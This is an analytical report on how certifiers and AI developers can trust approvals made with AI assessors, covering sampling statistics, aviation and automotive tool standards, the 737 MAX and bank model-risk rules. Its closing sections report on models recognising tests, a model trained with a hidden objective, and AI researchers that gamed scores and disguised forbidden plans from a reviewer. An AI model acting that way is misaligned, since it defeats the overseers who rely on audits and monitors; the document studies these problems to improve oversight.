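Suppose engineers fully re-examine 100 approved controllers drawn at random. If a share *f* of all approved controllers is faulty and the engineers recognise every fault, the probability that they find at least one faulty controller is

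1 − (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰.

This is about 95% when *f* is 3%, and about 45% when *f* is 0.6%. (The formula assumes a very large number of controllers. For 5 faulty ones among 815, the probability is 48%.) A sample without faults therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the faulty share is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.6% would take about 500 re-examinations without a fault, which is more than half of the year's approvals. The certifier could spread them over five years, but by then both the AI designer and the AI assessor would probably have changed.

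Finding exactly one faulty controller settles little. The 95% interval for the faulty share then runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, which includes both cases.

These figures depend on reviewers being able to recognise the faults. Every faulty controller in the sample is one that the AI assessor missed, and people may find those faults hard to spot too. Some rows of the table use the mammogram readers' two detection rates, only as an illustration.

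| Share of these faults that reviewers recognise | Chance of finding one if 3% are faulty | Chance if 0.6% are faulty | Limit on the faulty share after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 45% | 3.0% |
| 71% (as unaided readers) | 88% | 35% | 4.2% |
| 39% (as readers with AI) | 69% | 21% | 7.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | None |

The certifier can estimate which row applies to its reviewers by adding altered controllers to their sample, seeded with faults that the AI assessor missed during validation. It should also keep the AI assessor's report from the reviewers until they have finished. If the specification omits blocked outlets and the reviewers check only against the specification, they are in the bottom row for that fault, and the certifier learns nothing about it from a clean sample.

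The choice of controllers must also be random. PIP knew when its auditors were coming, and a manufacturer that knows which files engineers will read can prepare those files. Human review of the files that the AI assessor rates riskiest can be a useful addition, but it can't replace the random draw, because it leaves out the files that the AI assessor is wrongly confident about.

Finally, the reviewers need as much time as a full review took before the certifier used AI. An engineer with a deadline and a hundred files to clear will be tempted to skim, as reviewers with a queue already are.

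Under these conditions, the sample supports trust in the approval process as a whole, but not in any single approval. In the 3% case, it catches about 3 of the 25 faulty controllers and leaves 22 on the market. The certifier therefore has to decide beforehand what it will do when the sample reveals a faulty controller, such as suspending the AI assessor and reopening earlier approvals.

### Do reviewers lose the skill?

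Engineers who seldom review a whole controller may become worse at it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps during colonoscopy. In the three months before, 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI. According to The Hospitalist, each endoscopist had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and detection fell for most of them. Scientific American reports that the researchers believe continuous exposure to such tools can make clinicians less motivated and focused.

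The study compared two periods without random assignment. Sánchez points out that different patients, seasonal variation or some other trend could explain the drop, and that three months is too short to show whether it lasts.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in a later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

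| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the increase among inexperienced endoscopists while they used AI was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, they were no better or worse at the end than at the start.

The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, and in an earlier trial much of the benefit of AI came from small adenomas. If endoscopists lost the habit of looking for those, the Norwegian trial's results would not show it. Some inexperienced endoscopists also did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI while it was in routine use around them, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. A certifier's reviewers would be closer to the Polish group.

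The evidence for lost skill is therefore weak, but it covers only months. None of it concerns people who join a profession after AI has taken over the routine work and never learn to do that work without AI. Random re-examination protects against this as a side effect, because it gives engineers regular practice at full reviews.

### The signature

Accreditors insist that a person make the final decision. The argument is that somebody who must answer for an approval has a reason to ask awkward questions before giving it, and that anyone harmed knows whom to hold responsible. An AI system can't lose its licence or be cross-examined. Questions of responsibility are starting to arise in medicine. Sánchez cites an opinion article by Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises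 doctors to be able to justify following or rejecting an AI recommendation by something other than the fact that the system produced it, and to record that justification.

The objection is that a signature assures nothing if the signatory doesn't understand what she is signing. An engineer who signs 815 approvals a year and does nothing else has about two hours for each. Lumbroso argues that if an oversight rule requires only that somebody approve, people can satisfy it by rubber-stamping. His example is coding tools that prompt users to approve a command whose consequences they cannot judge in the time available.

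Accountability gives the signatory a motive to look for faults, but it can't help her see a timing fault, just as punishment couldn't help Hurwicz's guards see an invisible thief. It may even push her to agree with the AI assessor. Sánchez notes that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring it. The signatory may likewise find it safest to agree, since she would have to explain herself only if she disagreed.

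Lumbroso proposes that every consequential decision should be recorded with the condition that would have reversed it. The engineer might write that she approved the controller because it stopped the motor within 1.8 seconds on the test rig, warm and cold, and would have refused it at anything over 2 seconds. A colleague with only this record should be able to predict that she would refuse a controller that takes 2.3 seconds. If a record doesn't allow such predictions, nobody can tell whether the decision was a rubber stamp.

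An engineer can invent a condition afterwards, but others can then test it against her other decisions. Lumbroso contrasts this with criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges' use of discretion around the same risk scores followed racial patterns. Although the judges were named, nobody required them to record their individual reasons, so the pattern became visible only in a later statistical study.

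The signature is therefore a formality as evidence about the controller. But the engineer's record can be traced back to an anchor, such as the rig test, and the signature makes somebody responsible for whether that test took place.

### After an accident

Accident investigators start with physical evidence, such as a burnt-out motor, that they can examine without relying on an AI system's output. Investigation is therefore an anchor for trust, but only after harm has occurred, and only if someone recognises the harm and traces it to the controller.

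People who use an AI system may not be able to tell how often it fails. According to Sánchez, hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anybody evaluated it independently. A check against 38,455 hospital stays then found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the overall error rate. Investigators who look at one pump at a time would have the same problem, so certifiers need to collect failure reports from all customers and link each failure to the version of the AI assessor that cleared the design.

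MASAI shows how to turn such records into a test. The researchers counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which include some that screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the group screened with AI support and 1.76 in the other group, so the extra detections and lighter workload were not accompanied by more of these cancers. Certifiers could likewise assign controllers at random to AI-supported or ordinary review and count the failures in use. But such failures are rare, and MASAI needed about 100,000 women for its comparison. Certifiers would have to pool their results, and for reactors the wait would be far too long.

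### What a certifier would have to keep up

Suppose an engineer works 1,600 hours a year and needs 40 hours to fully review a pump controller, or 4 hours to check one the AI assessor rejected. Reviewing all 1,000 controllers by hand takes 40,000 hours, or 25 engineers. With the AI assessor, engineers check 185 rejections and fully review 100 approvals, which takes 4,740 hours, or about three engineers. Each would still do about 33 full reviews a year, compared with 40 before, so they would lose little practice.

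If the sample reveals a serious problem, the certifier has to suspend the AI assessor and reopen the other 715 approvals, which would take three engineers about six years, while new applications pile up. A certifier that cannot work without its AI assessor will be tempted to explain away problems found in the sample. It therefore needs reserve staff, perhaps shared with other certifiers, but each extra engineer reduces the saving that made the AI assessor attractive. Regulators already short of experienced people would find this especially hard.

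Reserve staff also need to practise without AI. Sánchez proposes regularly auditing clinicians' performance without AI and recording how often they disagree with it, but acknowledges that nobody has validated either as a safety measure. A certifier would need both, because if its engineers stop disagreeing with the AI assessor, the tool may have improved or they may have stopped judging for themselves. Testing the engineers without AI on deliberately planted faults can distinguish the two.

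### The right to refuse

Engineers can't re-examine a controller if they can't follow its design, so a certifier needs the right to refuse it even when nobody has found a fault. Otherwise a manufacturer could avoid human review by submitting code too complicated for anyone to understand.

Engineers could apply the rule by adapting Lumbroso's test. Two of them would study the file for a fixed time and separately predict what the controller will do in, say, twenty situations, including a cold restart and a leaking blockage. The laboratory would then test the controller in those situations. If the predictions were poor, the certifier would send the controller back to be simplified.

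Asking the AI designer for an explanation is not a substitute. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Explanations are more useful when they contain claims that people can check. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI systems set out their reasoning in structured records of claims, evidence and limits, which people can inspect, endorse and reuse. A pump designer's record might claim that a two-second delay after a restart is needed because the sensor is unstable until then, and an engineer could test that with a sensor and a stopwatch. The record may not describe how the AI designer arrived at the delay, but the certifier only needs to know whether the claim about the sensor is true.

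If a kernel has checked a formal proof that the code meets a specification, engineers don't need to read the code, but they still have to understand the specification and its assumptions about the pump.

The rule will exclude some sound designs. The loss is probably small for pumps, since a simpler controller will usually do. Refusing a sound design for a medical device could lead to deaths if patients have no alternative, and the certifier would have to weigh that against the risk of approving what its staff cannot assess. A manufacturer may also take a refused design to a more lenient certifier, so the rule would have to be part of the standard that all certifiers apply.

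## Where would existing rules for tools and delegated approval fail?

A right to refuse designs that nobody can understand would be a new rule, but existing rules already cover when engineers may accept a tool's output without checking it and when a regulator may let someone else approve a design on its behalf. Their drafters had compilers, test programs and human delegates in mind, and based the rules on assumptions that suit those.

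The tool rules bind manufacturers, so they would not apply to an AI assessor that a regulator runs on the files it receives. They still matter because a certifier that accepts a clean report from a manufacturer's AI tool is relying on that tool as an assessor.

### Aircraft software

Aircraft makers usually develop software under DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American organisation RTCA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way, though not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness rules, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). Software gets a level according to the harm its failure could do. Level A covers failures that could destroy the aircraft, and level D covers minor ones. A manufacturer has to meet 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D, and many of them require somebody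 to check the requirements, design, code or tests.

A tool needs qualification if it takes over or shortens one of these steps and nobody verifies its output. The companion standard DO-330 sets five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on the harm the software could do and on what the tool could get wrong. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, and Pothon's *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (2013) describe the scheme.

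| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also justifies dropping some other check | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, when it replaces only the check it performs | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A code generator belongs in the top row, and a program that checks whether code follows the company's coding rules belongs in the bottom row. At TQL-1, the tool's makers have to develop it about as rigorously as level A flight software. At TQL-5, the user specifies what the tool must do and tests it in the environment where it will run. Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) explains that the manufacturer doesn't need a separate qualification plan at this level.

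The lighter treatment makes sense because a checking tool that fails leaves the code no worse than it was, and other checks remain. Pothon describes these checks as a series of filters. If programmers leave 100 faults in a program, and code review catches 60% of them, a checking tool 95% and testing 80%, then 0.4 faults remain (100 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.2), assuming the misses are unrelated. If the tool misses 20% rather than 5%, 1.6 remain. A manufacturer that dropped the review and testing because it trusted the tool would be left with 5 faults if the tool missed 5%, and 20 if it missed 20%.

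### When an AI system also wrote the code

An AI designer can insert errors, so on level A software it would need to be qualified at TQL-1. No language model could reach that level, because its makers would have to trace the tool's design to written requirements, and none of the billions of numbers that training produces can be traced to a requirement. The manufacturer may still use the AI designer if somebody verifies the code.

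If an AI assessor does the verifying, it needs only TQL-5, the lightest qualification level, because it can miss errors but not insert them. That level assumes other checks will catch what the assessor misses. The AI designer needs no qualification, because the assessor checks its code. Without human programmers and reviewers, the only checks left may be the AI assessor and tests that an AI system wrote.

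Manufacturers already use a sound version of this arrangement, in which an unqualified generator writes code and a qualified program compares it with the design model line by line. This works because the comparing program follows fixed rules that don't depend on how the generator works. Two language models tend to make the same mistakes, so using one to check the other is a poor substitute for that program.

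DO-178C calls for independence in many of the level A checks. It defines independence as checking by someone other than the author, and it allows a tool to take that person's place. Two copies of one model, one writing and one reviewing, would arguably satisfy this wording.

Even the claim that a checking tool cannot insert an error becomes doubtful. An AI assessor might wrongly object to a pump controller's pressure limit of 8 bar and recommend 12. An engineer reading the report would probably look up the pipe's rating and ignore the recommendation. In an automated pipeline, the AI designer may change the limit and resubmit, and the AI assessor then passes a dangerous controller. None of the assessor's output is in the software, so a literal reading of the rules leaves the assessor at TQL-5.

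The scheme does offer protection for level A and B software, where an AI assessor could not replace other checks without reaching TQL-4. TQL-4 requires documents that describe everything the tool does and how its parts fit together, and evidence that it behaves accordingly. Pothon explains that a manufacturer who cannot produce these may still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but may claim credit only for the check the tool performs. For a language model, that restriction would be permanent. On level C and D software, however, TQL-5 is enough to replace other checks.

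DO-330 also contains a small regress, because toolmakers build their tools with compilers and test programs that may themselves need qualification. *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017), a paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for these standards, explains the rules. When nobody verifies a tool's output, the tool has to reach the new tool's level if it could put an error into the new tool, and TQL-5 if it could only miss one. The regress ends at TQL-5, because tools used to develop or verify a TQL-5 tool need no qualification.

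That is a sensible place to stop for a program that enforces coding rules, because its user can write an example of each forbidden construct and see whether the program flags it. There is no such list of serious faults, so the user of an AI assessor cannot fully test whether it finds them. The assessor would still enter the scheme at the same level. A manufacturer could have a second AI system mark the assessor's qualification tests, and DO-330 would not require the second system to be qualified.

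### Cars and industrial equipment

Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, engineers ask two questions about each use of a tool rather than sorting tools by kind.

1. Could a malfunction of the tool put an error into a safety-related part, or let one through? If not, the tool has impact class TI1 and needs nothing more. Otherwise it is TI2.
2. How likely is it that somebody or something will prevent or notice the malfunction? High confidence gives detection class TD1, medium confidence TD2, and anything less TD3.

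ISO 26262 classes a tool as TI2 if it could introduce an error or fail to detect one. A TI2 tool's confidence level ranges from TCL1, when its errors are most likely to be caught, to TCL3, when they are least likely to be. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. An AI assessor is always TI2 because it can let an error through. If a laboratory fully tests every controller whatever the AI assessor reports, the tests will probably reveal the errors it misses, so it is TCL1. That classification should change as soon as the laboratory reduces its testing of the controllers that the AI assessor cleared.

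The classifications can also be circular. A manufacturer might put its AI designer in TD1 because an AI assessor reviews the code, the AI assessor in TD1 because an AI system writes tests that would expose its misses, and the test writer in TD1 because the AI assessor reviews the tests. All three would be TCL1, so none would need qualification. The engineers could defend each classification on its own, but all three depend on the AI systems not sharing a blind spot.

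If a tool does need qualification, ISO 26262 offers four methods, and recommends the last two most strongly for the most dangerous functions.

**Increased confidence from use.** Engineers show that the tool has worked well on similar tasks in a similar environment, with systematic records of its malfunctions. This evidence applies only to the version they used. A compiler may stay the same for years, but AI developers may replace a model within months. If a certifier runs one version for six months on 500 controllers, 50 of them faulty, and knows that it missed none, it can claim with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 6%. The certifier would learn even this too late, because a missed fault is discovered when a pump fails, perhaps two years later, when the certifier is already using another version.

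**Evaluation of the tool's development process.** An auditor can check that an AI developer tracks its data and tests its models before release. These practices lower the risk of shipping the wrong file, but checking them gives little evidence of how many timing faults the model will miss.

To develop a tool to a safety standard, engineers would write requirements for it, derive a design from them, write code for each part of the design and test every part against its requirement. A trained model has no parts written to meet individual requirements. Its developers choose the data and the training method, and the ability to notice a missing response to a blocked outlet may emerge somewhere in the resulting model. The standard's process still suits the ordinary software around the model, which selects the files for it to read and records which version of the model read them. Faults in that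 software matter because an AI assessor cannot find problems in a file it never receives.

In **validation**, engineers test the tool against its stated requirements and study how it malfunctions. For an AI assessor, this means planting known faults and checking whether the assessor finds them, but it is hard to make planted faults resemble real ones. Validation is the only one of the four methods that gives direct evidence of the miss rate.

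IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics in industry, divides offline tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that ends up in the running program. A T2 tool supports testing or checking, and may fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces something that contributes directly or indirectly to the program. Engineers have to document what T2 and T3 tools do and assess how far they rely on them, but they need evidence that a tool conforms to its specification only if it is T3.

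An AI assessor looks like a T2 tool. But T3 includes tools that contribute "indirectly" to the program, and an AI assessor does this when its objections prompt an AI designer to rewrite code. A careful certifier could therefore insist on T3, an option DO-330 doesn't provide.

IEC 61508 also requires engineers to qualify each new version of a tool, though they may reuse old evidence if they can show that the new version is unlikely to contain significant new faults. For a compiler, they can judge this by reading the list of changes, but retraining can alter every number in a model, and nobody can list what changed in its behaviour. When the FDA's assistant Elsa moved to another company's model, this rule would not have allowed engineers to reuse any evidence about the old model.

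### What aviation's rule-makers are doing

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. EASA presents them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports that they concern AI that assists people or works with them in a team. The public could comment until March 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that in September the agency's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to the comments. A second proposal is to adapt the general rules to particular fields such as aerodromes.

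In June 2026 the agency also released a draft of the third issue of its concept paper on AI, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds guidance on systems that learn by trial and error and on "advanced automation", in which the human user may be far away or absent (EASA, 2026). Earlier issues went no further than AI that cooperates with a person.

These steps mostly treat AI as something the agency approves, but the agency may soon have to treat it as something that helps produce the approval. Ryan reports that Xcert AI, a tool for engineers working through certification requirements, was one of ten finalists in a competition at the agency's AI conference in Cologne in September 2026. If such a tool only finds the relevant paragraph, the engineer can check it by reading the paragraph, but DO-330 provides no suitable way to assess a tool that reports that a file meets every paragraph.

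FAA's *New ATM Requirement* (2024), a set of slides on certifying AI for air traffic management, lists reasons the agency's standards fit AI badly. Engineers cannot easily trace a learned model's output to a requirement, repeatable tests may work only if the model is frozen, and current practice does not accommodate probabilistic results. The slides also list conditions that must hold for AI to be suitable, including that wrong predictions have minor consequences. A false alarm from an AI assessor meets that condition, but a missed fault in flight controls does not.

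The first version of the framework in these slides covered only uses with low safety impact. A roadmap that the FAA published later in 2024 also proposed starting with low-risk uses, and distinguished AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service. Both are plans for approving AI products, and neither replaces the 2017 circular, under which manufacturers use DO-178C and DO-330 for conventional software, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

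DO-178C includes objectives for the exchange between manufacturer and regulator. Under that circular, if the FAA chooses not to take part, the manufacturer may count these objectives as met once it has produced the required documents. This rule deserves more attention now than when the FAA wrote it, because an AI system can produce the documents without anyone having thought about the aircraft. People used to spend months producing them, and might notice during that time that something was wrong.

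### The 737 MAX and the limits of delegation

The FAA delegates much of its work, so it need not take part in every approval. US law lets it delegate certification tasks to a "qualified private person", and since 2009 large manufacturers have held organisation-wide authorisations that let their own employees act for the agency. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under Boeing's authorisation, and an FAA office of around 45 people oversaw them.

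The MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In Boeing's first design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single sensor that measures the angle of the oncoming air could now trigger it. False readings from this sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

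A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's planned certification work was adequate. Boeing's documents described the system in fragments, so the panel found no complete evaluation of it as one function. In 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA that detailed the change to MCAS. The agency's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

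Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false MCAS activation within about four seconds. A House committee reported in September 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. The assumption kept MCAS out of the most serious hazard category, where it would not have been allowed to depend on one sensor.

An AI assessor that read both the flight test papers and the safety assessment might well have noticed 2.5 degrees in one and 0.6 in the other, and reported it to an engineer who could check both pages in a minute. AI assessors are useful for this sort of job. Given only the safety assessment, it would have found a consistent document. It could not have learned from either paper how long a frightened crew would take to respond. Finding that out required putting pilots in a simulator.

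An AI assessor could also repeat the failure when deciding which items the regulator reviews. Delegation is safe only if the regulator keeps the right items for itself, and at Boeing it chose them using risk classifications that the manufacturer had helped to make. If an AI system sorts thousands of design changes by whether they need a regulator's attention, it might treat a change like the one to MCAS as a small adjustment to a function already classed as moderate risk. The engineers who would have objected would then never see it, as happened in 2016.

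The FAA cannot legally appoint an AI system as a delegate, because a delegate must be a person. But a human delegate may use one, and the FAA sees only the delegate's finding. Among Boeing's human delegates, 39% of respondents to a 2016 survey reported undue pressure. An AI assessor does not feel that pressure, but it also cannot become uneasy about a change outside its assignment and call the regulator. Human delegates could do that, although too few did.

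The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each delegate a company proposes. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must also review the assumptions about pilots behind that feature. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. Vetting delegates would do little about the software they rely on. The duty to disclose is more promising, because manufacturers must report a dangerous kind of function regardless of its assigned risk class. A similar duty could cover changes that only AI systems have reviewed.

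The FAA also took back a physical check in November 2019, when its own inspectors began issuing the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue the certificates again in alternate weeks. This also lets the FAA compare its own weeks with Boeing's, much as a certifier can compare AI-supported reviews with ordinary ones.

### Effective challenge in banking

Banks have long used models to decide who gets a loan or to estimate how much a portfolio might lose, but they cannot take those models on trust. In 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance that made "effective challenge" the central defence against faulty models. This means that informed people with no stake in a model should criticise it, and that they need enough standing in the bank to force changes.

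JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show what happens without that standing. A trading unit in London kept exceeding its risk limit, and its staff wanted a new model that would show lower risk. The bank's reviewers approved it in January under pressure. The spreadsheets behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers where the modeller had meant to use their average. The bank later reported that this error probably made the risk look smaller than it was. The unit lost more than $6 billion. Someone could have found the error by recalculating a few cells by hand, so the reviewers lacked time and independence more than ability.

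*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rescinded the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026 and introduced a replacement written jointly with two other regulators. The text of the replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and its three conditions of expertise, independence and standing. It also advises banks to consider their models together, since several may fail at once if they share assumptions, data or methods. A panel of similar AI assessors carries the same risk, which none of the tool standards states as plainly.

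But the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too novel, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for ignoring it. The regulators also accept that an urgent business need may justify using a model before anyone has validated it, with closer monitoring in the meantime. Copying this exception would be unwise, because a certifier under a legal deadline could claim urgency at any time.

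In November 2026, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (the US government's new name for AI) announced a framework for examiners that covers some of what was excluded. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that it creates no requirements for banks. OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge a system by the consequences of its failure, its autonomy and how much human oversight it has, since a simple agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts memos. By that reasoning, a certifier should worry more about a modest tool that approves files than about a powerful one that summarises them. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if updates or new prompts change its behaviour.

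Agency staff prepared the framework with AI's help. A footnote states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content, but doesn't describe how the human checked it.

Effective challenge transfers to certifiers better than the tool rules do, because it concerns the people who question a model and doesn't depend on how the model works. Its weakness is that those people need expertise in the model. The Federal Reserve's text says that vendors may withhold a model's code, data and methods, and a certifier that uses a vendor's language model will usually know less about it than a bank knows about its credit model.

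Banks also have the advantage of learning, within a few years, which approved borrowers stopped paying. They can then compare their models' predictions with what happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. A bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. A certifier has the opposite problem, because the feedback it lacks is on the designs it approves, and its substitute for outcomes analysis is to re-examine a random sample of them.

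The possible repairs in this table are proposals that no standards body has adopted.

| Regime | Assumption | What fails with an AI assessor | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 | A checking tool can only miss errors, and other checks will catch them | AI systems may do the other checks too, and an AI designer may act on a mistaken objection | Require at least one check without AI for each objective, and a person's decision on each change |
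| ISO 26262 | Later steps expose the tool's errors, and past use predicts future performance | Later steps may share the blind spot, and the evidence expires with the version | Count only checks of a different kind as detection, and repeat the seeded-fault test for each version |
| IEC 61508 | Checking tools do not affect the program, and an update brings few new faults | Objections lead to rewritten code, and retraining can change any behaviour | Treat the AI assessor as T3 and every new model as a new tool |
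| Delegated approval | The regulator knows what it has delegated and hears of changes | An AI system may sort a dangerous change out of the regulator's sight | Make manufacturers disclose changes to critical functions, and have the regulator's engineers review a random sample of the rest |
| Model-risk guidance | Independent experts understand the model and can force changes | The vendor withholds how the model works, and the guidance excludes generative AI | Write access and notice of updates into the contract, and let the reviewers suspend the tool |

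## What changes when the product under assessment is itself an AI model?

The American banking guidance leaves out generative AI, and no American certifier has to approve a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models, before its release. The developer decides whether to release the model and publishes a system card, a long document describing the tests behind that decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers the model's ability to help make chemical and biological weapons, its ability to automate AI research, and the risk that it would act against its developers' intentions.

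Some of these tests use a program to compare the model's answer with an answer key. Nobody can write an answer key for testing whether a model stays honest under pressure, so developers use AI graders, which read what the model did and score it.

### An audit run by AI systems

Anthropic's broadest test of conduct is its automated behavioural audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, it has three steps.

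1. People write about 1,150 short descriptions of situations. An invented example is an AI assistant that discovers its manager hiding a safety defect.
2. An investigator model acts out each situation with the model under test, in 2,300 sessions altogether. It writes the instructions, the user's messages and the results of any tools, and it can rewind a conversation to try something else.
3. A judge model scores each session on about 30 kinds of behaviour.

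In July 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on this audit, ahead of three earlier models. Besides this ranking, a certifier would want to know how often the model does something dangerous. If 2,300 sessions include no case of some behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.13% (3 / 2,300), or 1,300 cases in a million sessions. Even this limit assumes the judge model would have recognised every case.

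Researchers can plant a fault in a model to measure what an audit misses. In 2025 an Anthropic team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four human teams found it. The company later gave this problem to an AI investigator, which succeeded in 13% of its runs, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many runs. Those AI systems are now old, but the method would work as well for current ones.

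### Products that can recognise a test

A language model can learn to recognise when it is being tested, because its training text includes descriptions of AI tests. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A pump cannot detect whether its outlet is blocked in a laboratory or in a cellar, and Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect emissions tests only because engineers had written software for that purpose.

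In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed AI models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That autumn Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned that it might be being tested in about 13% of its automated audit sessions.

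Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the sessions it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share *q* of the tests, the audit measures a rate of (1 − *q*) × 1%. That is 0.87% when *q* is 13%, close to the true 1%, but 0.1% when *q* is 90%. The share of sessions in which a model mentions being tested is only a lower limit on *q*, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

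Anthropic tried to measure how much recognising a test changes Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour by suppressing the internal signals associated with that recognition. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, that certain kinds of misbehaviour then rose modestly, especially complying with harmful instructions, while other evaluations changed little. This is the most direct evidence so far that recognising a test makes a model's results look better, and it suggests that the effect was small for that model. Suppressing the signals also alters the model, so some of the rise could have other causes.

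Measurements of evaluation awareness conflict for its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. The model mentioned being tested more often than the two models before it, but results from Petri, an open-source auditing tool, suggested that evaluation awareness had gone down. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that Anthropic seemed confident that Petri was wrong.

### Designer, product and assessor from one family

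AI models from the same company tend to share mistakes, and AI judges tend to favour models like themselves. A certifier of pumps can reduce these problems by choosing an AI assessor from a different company than the AI that designed the pump. Inside an AI developer, the assessor is often closely related to the model it assesses. Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, and the constraint is now how much of it people can review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

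Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work as researchers. Each copy tried to train one fault, such as deception or flattery, out of a small open model. It proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, sent it to a separate evaluator, and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On the seven faults for which experienced human researchers also submitted ideas, the best AI method beat the best human one. But the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

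Claude Opus 4.8 was also the reviewer. One copy read the code of every method and could refuse to let it run. After each run, a monitor scanned the records for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reread those the monitor had flagged. This confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these cases, the researcher had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

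The rereading could clear a flagged record but couldn't find cheating the monitor had missed, so 2.4% is only the share that was caught. If the monitor caught half of the cheating, the true share would be about 5%. Chen and colleagues note that their AI researchers were not trying hard to escape detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

The team's strongest protection was to have the operating system block the AI researchers' access to one benchmark for each fault, which did not depend on Claude's judgement. The leading method improved on the untrained model on all ten of these benchmarks. The team also found that improvements did not carry over when the AI researchers worked towards a single benchmark.

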